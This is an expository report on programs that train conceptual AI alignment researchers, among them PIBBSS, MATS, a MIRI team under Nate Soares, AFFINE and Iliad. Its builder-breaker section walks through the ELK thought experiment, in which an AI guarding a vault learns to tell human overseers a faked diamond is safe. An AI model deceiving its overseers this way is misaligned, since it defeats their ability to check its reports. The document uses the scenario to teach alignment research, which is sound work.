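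The number of papers is also a poor measure of how much they helped with alignment. Some were about other subjects, such as whether language models can replace people in psychology experiments. The Center for AI Safety didn't report whether technical researchers had changed what they worked on because of the fellows' arguments. Joe Carlsmith's doubts about "just thinking about it" suggest that philosophers are better at finding flaws in one another's positions than at reaching agreement. Finding flaws is still valuable in a young field with many untested assumptions.

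### London and the move toward current models

PIBBSS moved to London in 2024, where its 12 fellows spent three months at LISA, an office shared by many AI safety researchers. The organizers dropped the closing retreat for lack of money and later realized it had been more valuable than they had thought. They also hired a dedicated program director.

The new fellows were again more senior than the previous group, and more of them worked on existing machine-learning systems. Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, studied sparse autoencoders, tools that break down a language model's internal activity into "features" people can try to interpret. He found that some features appear together far more often than they would if they were independent, which is how researchers had often treated them. A few projects remained theoretical. Magdalena Wache developed a mathematical account of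 cause and effect between more and less detailed descriptions of the same system, and Mateusz Bagiński examined the basic concepts people use to talk about minds and agency.

PIBBSS reported that six of eight mentors rated the outcome of their project at least 7 out of 10. Eight of nine said they were "pretty likely" or "somewhat likely" to want to mentor again, and most considered the mentoring more useful than their typical work. Mentors are better judges of research quality than fellows, but these mentors were rating work they had supervised.

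One mentor described a fellow's work as "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp" (research on the inner workings of neural networks). That is a good result for a newcomer, but PIBBSS had originally hoped for insights that only an outsider could have had, and a better-than-average paper in an established area doesn't necessarily contain any.

By then PIBBSS was also addressing the problem it had found in 2022 in another way. In January 2024 it began supporting some researchers as "affiliates" for six months or more, and it paired theorists with experienced machine-learning engineers. This let a physicist or neuroscientist test an idea on a language model without first learning everything about such models. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, formerly of Refine, advised PIBBSS on which academics to approach.

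PIBBSS's best-known affiliate was Adam Shai, an experimental neuroscientist. Shai used computational mechanics, a theory from physics about what a system must track to predict a sequence. He and his colleagues reported evidence that a language model's internal activity represents its uncertainty in a geometric pattern that the theory predicts. PIBBSS said its engineering support significantly improved the experiments, and Shai went on to found Simplex, an organization that pursues the same approach. This is close to an ideal case of knowledge carrying over from another field, but it took longer than a summer, and Shai already had more than a decade of research experience.

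Ryan Kidd of MATS donated $25,000 to PIBBSS and explained his reasons on its fundraising page. He thought the field was short of "connectors", people who link exploratory theory with experiments and sometimes start new lines of research. He believed a program to develop them would ideally last 12 to 24 months. By that standard the PIBBSS fellowship is much too short, and six months as an affiliate is half the low end of that range.

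Kidd also worried that PIBBSS was moving away from speculative research toward more mainstream work on interpreting AI models. He wrote that this might attract more funding but would be a mistake, because the field needed somewhere for "weird ideas". PIBBSS seems to have shared part of this concern, since its plans for 2025 included a better balance between technical and theoretical work.

Experiments on current models give newcomers feedback and help in producing work that others can assess, both of which the 2022 fellows lacked. But a program that chooses projects for those reasons will tend to choose fewer slow conceptual ones, where the first fellows' existing skills were most useful.

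### A new name and a second hemisphere

The 2025 fellowship added a track on cooperation between AI systems. PIBBSS had supported about 50 researchers when applications opened, and it had more than 73 alumni by mid-2026. It reviewed each of its first three summers in some detail. For later summers, its public announcements list employers that have hired alumni, including Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute. They don't report how many projects went well or any ratings from mentors, so they don't show whether PIBBSS found the balance it wanted.

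The organization now calls itself Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, but has kept the old name for the fellowship. PrincInt offered fellows $4,000 a month and help with housing for the summer 2026 program in London. It also advertised two-year postdoctoral positions with the Fields Institute, a mathematics research center in Toronto, on the mathematical foundations of interpreting AI models. These positions are long enough to meet Kidd's standard, but they are in the area he had warned against favoring. PrincInt also planned a research residency with Iliad.

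PIBBSS (2026) announced its first winter fellowship, in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027, with about 20 places. The fellowship is mainly for people with a doctorate or close to one. Each fellow works with a mentor and presents the results at a final symposium. Applicants don't need a project in mind, because the organizers help them develop one during the interviews. The call lists mathematics first among the relevant fields but also includes political theory, one of the fields PIBBSS struggled to recruit from in its first year.

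## Theory streams in MATS: learning from one mentor

In MATS, short for ML Alignment and Theory Scholars, each scholar spends two or three months in one mentor's stream, working in that person's area. PIBBSS, by contrast, let a few of its fellows work without a mentor.

The case for this kind of apprenticeship follows from Nate Soares's difficulty explaining his taste in problems. A researcher who can't write down a rule for choosing the next step may still recognize when a student chooses badly. With enough feedback on their choices, the student may learn to choose well without anyone stating the rule. One MATS scholar thought over 90% of the program's effect came from talking with the mentor and "noticing slight misconceptions about various things".

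Learning from one mentor works only if the mentor has good judgment and corrects the student often. Students may also absorb the mentor's assumptions, which is why Adam Shimi ran Refine without specialist mentors.

### How MATS matches scholars with mentors

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative started MATS in partnership with the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, according to Longterm Wiki's *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger*. A participant in the 2021–22 pilot later wrote, in a comment on *What I Learned Running Refine*, that the pilot had been more open-ended and more focused on diversity than later programs, which were closer to apprenticeships. The participant had found the openness helpful but didn't know whether the organizers had intended it, and hadn't decided whether the change was for the better.

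By 2023 the apprenticeship model was well established. Candidates applied to particular mentors, many of whom set their own selection tests. One mentor asked whether "Bayesian expected utility maximizer" is the "True Name" of a generally powerful intelligence, meaning a definition exact enough to rely on even when a powerful system optimizes against it. An interpretability mentor asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem.

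Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023), in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, report that 69 of 461 applicants were accepted, and that acceptance rates ranged from 0% for one mentor to 31% for another. MATS considered mentors' time its scarcest resource, so it chose to risk rejecting strong applicants rather than admit weak ones.

About a quarter of the scholars had complete control over their research direction, another quarter received a project or picked one from a list, and the rest were somewhere in between. Only the scholars with some freedom got much practice choosing a problem.

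The mentors also helped decide who could stay for an extension, which gave scholars a reason to hide their difficulties, much as Arthur had at AIRCS. MATS therefore hired five coaches who did not tell the mentors what scholars said to them. It soon came to think that the drawbacks of strict confidentiality were too great, and planned to have the coaches pass on some information if the scholar consented.

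### John Wentworth's exercises

John Wentworth, a participant in MIRI's 2019 writing day, used his summer 2022 stream to test his ideas about producing strong researchers. *MATS Models* (Wentworth, 2022) starts from the problem that very few of the enormous number of possible theories are useful. Experiments provide a lot of information for narrowing them down, but measuring things at random would take an impossible number of experiments, so researchers also need theory to decide what to measure. Because few people are good at both, Wentworth put his scholars in teams of three, each with a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator".

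The distillitator helped the theorist turn vague ideas into mathematics, then explained the team's work to outsiders. The distillitator was supposed to ask for examples and repeat back what they had understood, but not to offer ideas or argue, because a helper who suggests improvements can easily replace a half-formed idea with a different one.

Scholars practiced these habits in several exercises. In one, they read the abstract of an unfamiliar paper and made up a concrete example after each sentence, while a partner complained that the example wasn't concrete enough. Wentworth found that practically nobody complained enough. In another, they took a concept such as stable equilibrium and looked for examples unlike any they had seen. This was meant to help them recognize the concept in new situations and identify its essential parts.

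The most ambitious exercise was the "game tree" of alignment. About 15 people listed strategies for aligning AI, then ways each strategy could fail, ways to fix those failures, and ways the fixes could fail. Many participants found the resulting document unmanageable, though Wentworth enjoyed the chaos. He believed most newcomers waste years on dead ends, and hoped they would instead notice which difficulties kept coming back.

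His main example was ontology identification, the problem of connecting a goal stated in human concepts to an AI system that may represent the world using different concepts. Wentworth, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant had reached this problem by different routes. By Wentworth's account, Christiano spent years on other approaches, then reached it within months of adopting a similar method. Their agreement is encouraging, but the three knew one another's work, and Wentworth himself judged that they had converged and that Christiano's earlier approaches were dead ends.

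Wentworth didn't know whether the exercises had any lasting effect. An exercise on designing experiments depended heavily on his own feedback, so other teachers couldn't easily copy it. The training lasted three weeks, but he thought he would need "more like a year" to produce researchers with skills like his. That year would include much more technical study and long attempts to solve very hard problems outright. He had spent at least a month on each of several such problems himself.

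### One scholar's six weeks

That autumn Wentworth gave a longer version of the training online, with four sessions a week for six weeks, most about an hour long. A scholar named Rohan described every session in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*.

On the first day, pairs of scholars had to find something about alignment they disagreed on, then switch partners and find another disagreement. Rohan discovered how few opinions of their own they had. Later that week, Wentworth set up a toy car track on a table and asked small groups to predict where a ball rolling off it would land. They could ask for measurements and had to catch the ball in a cup, ideally on the first try.

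The second week was the hardest. Scholars trained a small neural network to recognize handwritten digits, then tried to measure how its errors changed as its internal settings changed. Rohan and some of the others didn't get far. Wentworth recorded lectures on the linear algebra they had been missing, but too late to help that group.

In the theory week, scholars read a post by Andrew Critch about the boundaries between agents and their surroundings. Groups of two or three then had about ten minutes to define a boundary mathematically. Everyone then took one group's definition, looked for mistakes and tried to make it more precise. Because the definition relied on control, they had to define control too. They also asked what the definition implied about confining an AI system, and what would go wrong if people relied on it. Nobody thought they had found the right definition, but Rohan was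 surprised that interesting ideas came so easily.

This is close to conceptual research on a small scale, and it gave beginners quick feedback because a flaw in a definition can show up within minutes. The next step, in which scholars had to state and prove a conjecture about a concept like boundaries, went worse. Rohan couldn't think of a suitable conjecture and used a statement that didn't really make sense.

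Many scholars had turned an intuition into a definition and stopped there, so they had nothing to prove. For example, a group might define an agent's boundary as whatever carries all the influence between the agent and its surroundings. It would still need a claim to prove, such as that the agent can't know more about its surroundings than has passed through the boundary. Wentworth took the blame for the scholars stopping at definitions. He had run the session before with people selected differently, who had needed quite different help, and he hadn't realized that this group would need to hear that a conjecture derives some properties from others.

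In the fifth week, scholars looked for existing evidence about alignment proposals. One such proposal is to have two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Jury trials work similarly and often get things wrong, which Wentworth considered a bad sign. Rohan was inclined to agree but wanted to hear the best case for the proposal first.

In the last week, Wentworth commented on each scholar's plans in front of the group. Rohan enjoyed this but thought most of the value was in learning what Wentworth found interesting, which people could also learn from his posts. If so, the session added little to the posts. Rohan also thought the feedback would have been more useful with a more concrete plan, and an apprentice with a half-finished project would have had one.

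Rohan didn't finish the main writing assignment, which was to explain a piece of mathematics slightly beyond their grasp, but left clearly preferring theory and writing to experiments. Wentworth agreed that many of the exercises needed more time.

### Vanessa Kosoy's lectures and reading list

Vanessa Kosoy's stream began from existing mathematics. According to MATS's *Agent Foundations*, her learning-theoretic agenda attempts to define general intelligence and value alignment mathematically, using computational learning theory, the study of what a program can learn from limited data. Researchers in this area often measure a learner by its regret, the difference between the reward it received and the reward it would have received by following the best strategy from the start. A proof that regret stays small is a guarantee about how the learner will behave.

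In the winter of 2024, Kosoy gave her scholars a series of lectures, which she published as *Video lectures on the learning-theoretic agenda*. She also had them use her *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list*, which includes papers on regret and on learners that can't start over after a mistake, and work on decision theory by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares.

Kosoy (2025), in *[Closed] Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*, proposed a separate program in which participants would choose a project from her list and work on it alone or in a group. Students working from such a list can be fairly confident that each problem is worth solving and that somebody sees a way to start. But the mentor has already decided which problems are worth working on, and that decision is the hardest to teach. Wentworth's scholars practiced inventing definitions from scratch and often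 got stuck, whereas Kosoy's could build on a theory that already had definitions and proofs.

### A shrinking share of theorists

*SERI MATS Program Winter 2022 Cohort* (2022) lists 17 mentors, of whom about six did mainly conceptual or mathematical work: Critch, Wentworth, Soares, Kosoy, Stuart Armstrong and Vivek Hebbar. In summer 2023, MATS had 60 scholars and 15 mentors. Only Wentworth and Hebbar remained of the six, and none of the five new mentors was clearly a theorist. The share of mentors who were theorists had fallen from about a third to about one in seven, though a few mentors are hard to classify.

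MATS then grew quickly. Longterm Wiki lists 98 scholars and 57 mentors for summer 2025, and MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 120 scholars and 100 mentors for the following summer.

MATS asks scholars to rate the program and mentors to rate their scholars, but Rocket and colleagues report the results for whole cohorts. Most scholars in 2023 didn't work on theory, so high ratings are almost no evidence of how well MATS teaches it. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* likewise covers alumni of all kinds. It quotes one who was doing "prosaic agent foundations" at MIRI, so at least one continued in the area.

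### The dispute over quick feedback

About a third of the summer 2023 projects involved testing or demonstrating what AI models can do, and a fifth involved interpretability. One reader of the retrospective worried that MATS was favoring projects with clear feedback and legible output over speculative and neglected ones. When asked what the right numbers would be, the reader tentatively suggested half as much or less.

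Ryan Kidd of MATS disagreed. He called MATS "principally a program for prosaic AI alignment at the moment" and argued that projects that often "touch reality" tend to do the most to reduce the risk from AI. MATS supported speculative research mainly as a hedge, and because it might help the field find a new paradigm. He noted that the summer's projects included agent foundations and several other neglected areas. He acknowledged that funders' preferences influenced the choice of mentors, and said MATS was looking for other funders so it could make more speculative bets.

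Kidd's reply shows that the emphasis was deliberate, but not that it was right. In 2023 MATS had little choice of mentors anyway, since it had turned down only about two of the people who offered. As the program grew, its preferences came to matter a great deal. *MATS mentor selection* reports that for winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 scholars, while MATS expected to have about 80 places.

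MATS wanted to base its choices on what experts from different parts of the field thought of each research direction. This is a sensible way to avoid one person's prejudices, but it may work against conceptual research, because experts disagreed even about MIRI's finished results.

Scholars have their own reasons to choose legible projects. At the end of the 2023 program, 75% still considered their publication record an obstacle to a career in alignment, and MATS's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* found that the largest AI companies most wanted experienced experimenters. According to a reply from MATS, some mentors told scholars to worry less about output and change direction often to develop better taste, but scholars who follow this advice may have less work to show.

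*An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* made nearly the opposite complaint. It argued that too much alignment research resembled philosophy, with long chains of reasoning built on intuition, and urged researchers to think harder about their methods.

### What MATS offers in theory in 2026

Theory is now one of seven tracks at MATS, which describes it as a bet that experiments on today's models won't settle some of the hardest alignment questions. For this track, MATS wants people who can do serious mathematics and are willing to work on problems "where the right formalization is itself part of the work". MATS scheduled the autumn program for ten weeks, from September 28 to December 4.

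The clearest example of agent foundations is Abram Demski's stream on when people can justifiably trust AI systems. Demski offers each scholar a one-hour individual meeting every week and a two-hour group meeting, and aims to settle on a topic with them by the second week. MATS says a candidate's fit is "roughly proportional to philosophical skill times mathematical skill". Candidates probably need philosophy to judge which theorems are worth proving and mathematics to prove them.

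Other streams use mathematics to study neural networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, hosts scholars in its office, where they meet a mentor for at least an hour a week and spend about a quarter of their time collaborating or learning about other people's research. Scholars in a London stream look for ways to estimate a quantity by reasoning about its structure instead of the usual random sampling. Another stream covers singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models learn, and one covers whether AI systems could have moral status.

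The track also includes work on making AI systems secure and on improving collective decisions, so it contains less conceptual alignment research than its size suggests. Ten weeks is still far short of the year Wentworth wanted, but scholars who do well can apply for another six to 12 months, which would give them about as much time as he recommended. In recent cohorts, MATS accepted roughly 80% of extension applicants.

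### Thomas Kwa's year under Nate Soares

In September 2022, Thomas Kwa joined a small team at MIRI to do conceptual research under Soares. The team wasn't part of MATS, but many of its members had no research experience beyond that program, and two joined from it partway through. Hebbar, who had brought the team together, was also a MATS mentor, supervising newcomers while still learning from Soares.

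Kwa looked back on the year in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023). The team set out to understand the "sharp left turn", Soares's idea that an AI system's abilities may carry over to new situations better than its good behavior does. It later studied how idealized goal-seeking minds work. The team usually examined a problem for a few days to a few months, found it intractable or irrelevant, and dropped it. Kwa felt they "learned very little from these experiences". He was disappointed with the output and went part-time after about six months, though he had learned to think more concretely about cognition, the main skill Soares wanted to teach.

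Soares met the team for about four hours a day during one week in every six. Assuming five-day weeks, that averages more than three hours a week, well above the one hour that MATS now promises. But the visits were so far apart that a mistake made just after one could go uncorrected until the next. Kwa would have preferred a short meeting every week, but Soares said this would be a greater burden on him.

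The conversations were difficult too. Soares used unfamiliar concepts and analogies, and became visibly distressed when he thought someone was on the wrong track. Kwa said this had conditioned the team to disagree with Soares less. Kwa had many disagreements with Soares and thought he could be talked out of about a third of them, but he was afraid to raise them all, so he missed some of the corrections that make an apprenticeship worthwhile.

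Soares's method was to find two conflicting intuitions, one that something is possible and one that it isn't, and to work through examples and theorems until the conflict disappeared. The team practiced on free will. A driver who passes a cliff feels able to swerve off it, yet in a deterministic universe the driver couldn't have. Kwa thought this was just a confusion about the word "could". He got better at analyzing a conflict once he had one, but he never learned to find a promising one and didn't really know how Soares did it, though an apprenticeship is supposed to pass on this kind of unwritten judgment.

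Jeremy Gillen, who joined in May 2023, had a much better time. He agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment, but said he had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life. He found Kwa's wish for concrete problems odd, because much of the skill was in turning a vague confusion into a concrete problem.

In one example Gillen gave, he wanted a simple model of an agent that could improve its beliefs without changing what its goal meant, so he designed one whose picture of the world was made of parts it could replace separately. Peter Barnett, another member, noticed that this agent couldn't plan to gather evidence. To do that, it would have to predict its own future planning, which led the team back to problems behind MIRI's earlier work on self-trust and logical induction. Gillen now understood why people had worked on those problems, though the team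 had discovered nothing new to the field.

Timing and temperament help explain why the two accounts differ. Barnett said that the team understood what Soares wanted only around June 2023, after months of work he didn't consider promising. Gillen had arrived just before this, while Kwa had been through the months of confusion and was part-time by then. Hebbar was still excited about a direction that began at the end of June and credited it to Soares's mentoring. Hebbar was also more comfortable than Kwa with problems nobody had formally defined.

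Kwa argued that people should practice on problems they can solve at least half the time, and the team's problems were much harder than that. Gillen's example suggests that a student can instead learn a lot by working on a problem that others have already solved, with a mentor who knows the answer and can tell whether the student is getting closer.

Secrecy made the work harder. Soares kept most of his detailed ideas from the team because he thought they might help people build more powerful AI, and the team shared little with outsiders for the same reason. When they finally talked to Buck Shlegeris, he pointed out enough problems that Kwa said he would have left earlier if he had heard them sooner. In the comments on *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, Kwa put the chance that sharing Soares's way of thinking would have been dangerous at roughly 2.5% to 7.5%. Soares replied that, under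 his agreement with Hebbar, the team was supposed to rely on Hebbar's judgment about what to share, not on Soares's. He said he had tried to tell them this, perhaps without success.

Soares also said that he had never offered to be a real mentor. He recalled that when Hebbar asked him to mentor the group, he was happy to provide money but "reluctant to invest significant personal attention". They settled for occasional attention, and both were sad about it. This makes his behavior easier to understand. Kwa had known that Soares's time would be limited, and didn't think the team would have done better without him, because learning his approach was the whole point of the project.

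Kwa came to doubt that this kind of research was worth much investment. In the 1940s, he argued, theorists tried to work out the basis of life from first principles, but it took X-ray images to reveal the structure of DNA. A reader called aysja replied that theory had guided that search, because the physicist Erwin Schrödinger had already reasoned that genes must be stored in something stable enough to last and irregular enough to carry information. Kwa recommended the reply to his readers. But Schrödinger's idea helped because biologists had a molecule to look for and instruments to find it with, and Kwa's team had nothing similar.

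Kwa decided to look for projects with better feedback. According to METR's *Thomas Kwa*, he then did interpretability research through MATS before joining METR, which evaluates AI models.

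## Peer teaching and mathematics courses in 2026: AFFINE and Iliad

Apprenticeships require mentors to have enough time, and Nate Soares had little for Thomas Kwa's team. In the spring of 2026, a new group, AFFINE, held a month-long seminar in which beginners did much of the teaching. In April, Iliad, an organization for applied mathematics in alignment, started a full-time course that relied on specialist teachers and mathematical exercises.

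### A month in a Czech chateau

AFFINE's *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar (1 month focused upskilling)* advertised 30 free places at Hostačov, near Prague, from April 28 to May 28. AFFINE wanted promising newcomers and valued truth-seeking and fast learning far more than knowledge of mathematics or machine learning. It didn't expect participants to produce new research during the month. They would read about a topic, discuss it, and then teach it to someone else, often one to one, to make sure they understood it. After receiving many applications, AFFINE opened an online version, which Bagiński and Roberts announced in *Applications open for the Online wing of the AFFINE Superintelligence Alignment Seminar*.

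Several people involved in AFFINE had been through earlier programs. Mateusz Bagiński, who created it, was a PIBBSS fellow in 2024. The other core organizers, Julia Persson and Noa Hölzer, came from Orthogonal, the nonprofit that Tamsin Leake founded after Refine. The 19 mentors included Abram Demski, Vanessa Kosoy and Richard Ngo. Some stayed for the whole month, and others came for part of it or spoke remotely. AFFINE scheduled talks and workshops on four days a week and left two for more informal sessions that participants could propose.

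The organizers also built an app that collected readings and let participants list topics they were willing to explain. Someone who wanted to learn about an unfamiliar decision theory could look for a volunteer and arrange to meet the next day.

AFFINE preferred peer teaching to assigning mentors, partly because there aren't enough good mentors. It also thought working under a mentor discourages the "heroic agency" it hoped to see in people who might found a new theory. Participants could explore more freely without a single guide watching them, and teaching an idea would force them to reorganize what they knew.

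Teaching is a good way to find the gaps in your own understanding. If you can't explain to a friend why a system that trusts all its own proofs can prove anything, you haven't understood the Löbian obstacle. But this works best for ideas that somebody has already worked out. It is less clear how beginners can teach one another to choose a promising problem, and two of them can easily agree on the same mistake. One MATS scholar valued hearing from a mentor about "slight misconceptions", which another beginner would be likely to miss.

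### Guessing what the organizers wanted

AFFINE told participants that it wouldn't judge them on their output or on how many concepts they learned. Participants didn't believe this and tried to work out what the organizers secretly wanted. According to one attendee, the organizers held a compulsory session halfway through the month and told everyone to stop, because far too much effort was going into legible output.

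AFFINE reports that stating the goal outright finally worked. The organizers told participants that they were there for "ambitious, holistic theory work", not experiments or anything they could make much headway on in a month. The organizers only wanted them to look in the right kind of direction.

AFFINE attributes the guessing to people's expectation that others will judge them on output, because that is how the world works. The call for applications suggests a more specific reason. If AFFINE could raise the money, about ten of the most promising participants would continue for a full year. It would choose them partly for how well they worked with others, which it hoped would keep the competition friendly. But anyone who wanted one of those places had good reason to wonder what would impress the organizers, much as Arthur had at AIRCS.

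Stating the goal may also have given participants a new way to please people. AFFINE admits that it can't measure how freely participants were thinking and instead cites the number of whiteboards they filled and refilled, but participants could also have filled whiteboards to impress someone.

A month after the seminar, participants rated how strongly they would recommend it at 9.1 out of 10 on average, its effect on their model of the alignment problem at 8.6, and its long-term effect on their productivity at 8. They were still in touch with about seven people they had met there. One participant, quoted by AFFINE, said that similar events usually last a day or a weekend, which forces people to rush. These ratings have the usual weakness of satisfaction scores, and the 8.6 is also hard to interpret because a large change in someone's view of a problem doesn't necessarily make that view more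 accurate.

Some participants wanted to work in governance or public communication and had no plans to do research. The organizers first saw this as a flaw in a theory seminar, but changed their minds when these participants said the seminar had been much more useful to them than governance events. AFFINE now wants to include such people deliberately.

AFFINE plans a second seminar for January 2027. The organizers will state its purpose from the start and begin with the hardest problems and the obvious gaps in existing theories. Participants will then have fewer scheduled activities and more time at the whiteboards. The app will match people by their ideas as well as by the articles they have read. Each participant will also have a mentor for general guidance. This partly abandons the case against assigned mentors, which is probably wise. Before the seminar, the organizers want to study John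 Wentworth's MATS training and MIRI's workshops.

### The builder-breaker exercise

AFFINE also plans workshops on research skills, including an exercise called builder-breaker, in which a builder proposes a solution and a breaker describes a case where it would fail. The terms come from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which applies the method to a story about a diamond.

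An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery too complicated for people to follow. For each plan it considers, the system predicts what the vault's camera will show, and people approve the plans that seem to keep the diamond safe. A plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake would look fine on camera. But if the system predicts that footage correctly, it presumably has information about the swap. The problem is to get the system to report that information.

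The builder suggests training the system to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" in simple situations, where people are sure of the answer, hoping it will then stay honest in complicated ones. The breaker replies that the system might instead learn to say whatever a person watching the camera would say. In simple situations that person is always right, so an honest system and an imitator give identical answers, and training cannot favor the honest one. They differ only when a fake fools the person, and then the imitator says the diamond is safe.

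The builder now proposes that someone operate the vault by hand and try to trick the people watching. The operator knows what happened and can supply the right answer when the observers are wrong, which would expose a system that imitates the observers. The breaker imagines a system that instead imitates a much better observer who checks for every trick a person could think of. This system passes all the operator's tests, but it will still report that the diamond is safe if the swap depends on physics that nobody understands.

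The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a different proposal, in which the builder rewards systems whose answers vary more, because an imitator always says yes when the camera shows a diamond, while an honest system sometimes says no. The breaker points out that an imitator could also vary its answers by randomly picking a situation that fits the picture.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so the breaker doesn't have to show that a failure is likely. But the failure has to be clear-cut, and the builder can ask for more detail and try to show that the breaker's story is inconsistent.

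This is useful for beginners because they can get an objection within minutes, without waiting for anyone to build such a system. It can also help them frame a problem. In the diamond example, the builder's ideas keep failing because people can only reward answers that look right to them, which is much more precise than "the AI might deceive us". Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* recommends playing the game on the whole alignment problem until you have a vaguely plausible plan, then asking which of its terms you would have to define before you could judge it. Words that keep coming up, such as "agent" and "values", are the ones that most need clarifying.

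The breaker can also show that a safe plan isn't enough. In *An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk* (2023), which describes a workshop version, the builder proposes an AI that only makes predictions. The breaker asks what happens if a competitor builds a more dangerous kind of AI six months later. The builder then has to say how the predictions would help.

A reader of Demski's post objected that the game makes people give up on simple ideas too early. If you treat every speculative danger as a certainty, you design around one after another and end up with contorted proposals. The reader preferred to ask which training conditions would make a system model its own feedback, a question that experiments can help answer. Demski replied that a builder is free to make this argument, and suspected that the problem was how people play the game. Beginners seem especially likely to play it badly,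 since inventing a counterexample is easier than judging how much it matters. An experienced referee would help, so the exercise may work better with the mentors AFFINE is bringing back.

### Is framing the skill to train?

AFFINE also teaches framing because it expects AI to take over much of the other work. Companies can train a model most easily when a computer can check its answers, as with code and proofs, so models should improve faster at solving well-specified problems than at finding the right question. If companies hand alignment research to AI systems, which AFFINE thinks will happen by default, progress will depend on people who understand the problem well enough to direct the work.

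Recent results in mathematics strongly support what AFFINE says about well-specified problems. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) lists some from this year. In May, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. In September, OpenAI settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids, with a proof, and in October it solved hundreds of other open questions. On November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Anthropic's AI, Claude. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) explains that the proof was about 17 million lines of computer-checkable code.

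Mathematicians had stated all these problems long before AI solved them. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) suggests classifying research by whether people formulated the question, AI refined it, or AI came up with it. The Riemann hypothesis belongs in the first group. People chose famous problems for AI to work on, so these results don't show that AI is bad at asking questions.

In a 2026 lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao said that AI is already strong at generating proofs and is quickly getting better at checking them, while explaining results and fitting them into the rest of mathematics still takes a lot of human work. This is the best-known account of what is left for people, but it doesn't settle the matter. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) points out that all these stages come after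 someone has a statement to prove.

Some older evidence bears directly on conceptual work. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected 951 critiques of arguments on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. They rated the critiques themselves, then compared their ratings with those of AI models.

One of the arguments is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the argument fails because its first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong, since that premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes. The moral claim comes from the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The human raters scored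 the critique's strength between 0 and 0.1 out of 1, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9.

Cooper and colleagues found that models with greater general ability were also better at judging arguments, but that letting a model reason at length before answering didn't typically help. The second finding fits AFFINE's view, because this kind of reasoning had brought rapid progress in mathematics and coding. The first fits less well, since it suggests that conceptual judgment improves with general ability. The models tested are also more than a year old, and judging a critique is easier than framing a problem.

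Researchers have begun to let AI choose questions too. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), AI agents proposed 77 questions across nine fields and carried out five projects without human help with the research. People still set the general area, and small changes in their descriptions of it coincided with large changes in the agents' proposals. The procedure was designed to avoid questions with no publicly available true answer, which would rule out most conceptual alignment research.

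Alignment research shows a similar pattern. Anthropic had AI agents invent training methods to correct ten kinds of bad behavior in models, and the best methods significantly reduced the behavior, even in models up to 4.7 times larger. But the agents worked by raising scores on safety benchmarks, so they already had a measure of success.

So far, AI seems to be much better at solving problems than at framing them, but the gap may partly reflect what people have asked it to do. *More Than Can Be Said* (2026) observes that researchers usually treat a model as an assistant on a problem that is already clearly defined. The gap could also close quickly. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports a general feeling among mathematicians that AI reasoning went through a "phase transition" in eight or nine months. That is less than the year or so that Wentworth thought it would take to train one good researcher.

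AFFINE also points out that it's very hard to evaluate work you couldn't do yourself, which would be true even if the gap closed. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof that nobody understands. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". A computer can't check in the same way that a definition of "agent" captures what matters. Even if AI systems start proposing good definitions, somebody will have to recognize them, so the breaker's skills may stay useful for longer than the builder's.

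### Iliad's mathematics courses

Iliad chooses people mainly for their mathematical ability. AI has advanced quickly in mathematics, but researchers still need to understand a theorem to tell whether it is relevant to alignment.

Iliad's two main programs grew out of a research residency it ran with PIBBSS in London in early 2026. The residency was for people with research experience in mathematics or a related field. Each resident would work with a mentor and finish with a research proposal, and Iliad would help them look for another 6 to 24 months of funding. The call listed 35 possible topics and marked 20 as more developed. Tiling, embedded agency and rational preferences weren't among the 20, so residents who chose these parts of agent foundations would have had to frame more of the problem themselves.

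Iliad's *Announcement* then split teaching and research into two programs, a course called the Iliad Intensive and a mentored research program called the Iliad Fellowship. Iliad ran the Fellowship's first cohort with PrincInt. People who do very well in the Intensive can go on to the Fellowship.

| | Residency | Intensive | Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| First planned dates | January to February 2026 | April 2026 | June to August 2026 |
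| Length | 6 weeks | Usually 4 weeks | About 3 months |
| Main activity | Starting a line of research with a mentor | A new subject each day | Research with a mentor |
| Intended result | A research proposal | A broad knowledge of technical alignment | Substantial research |

In April, Iliad accepted 16 of 40 applicants for the Intensive. They studied from ten to six, five days a week, through lectures, reading, discussion, coding and mathematical exercises. Each received $5,000 for travel and housing. Most participants have a degree in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science, but an organizer told one person, who had taken courses in calculus and probability and taught themselves linear algebra and real analysis, that they would probably have been accepted in April.

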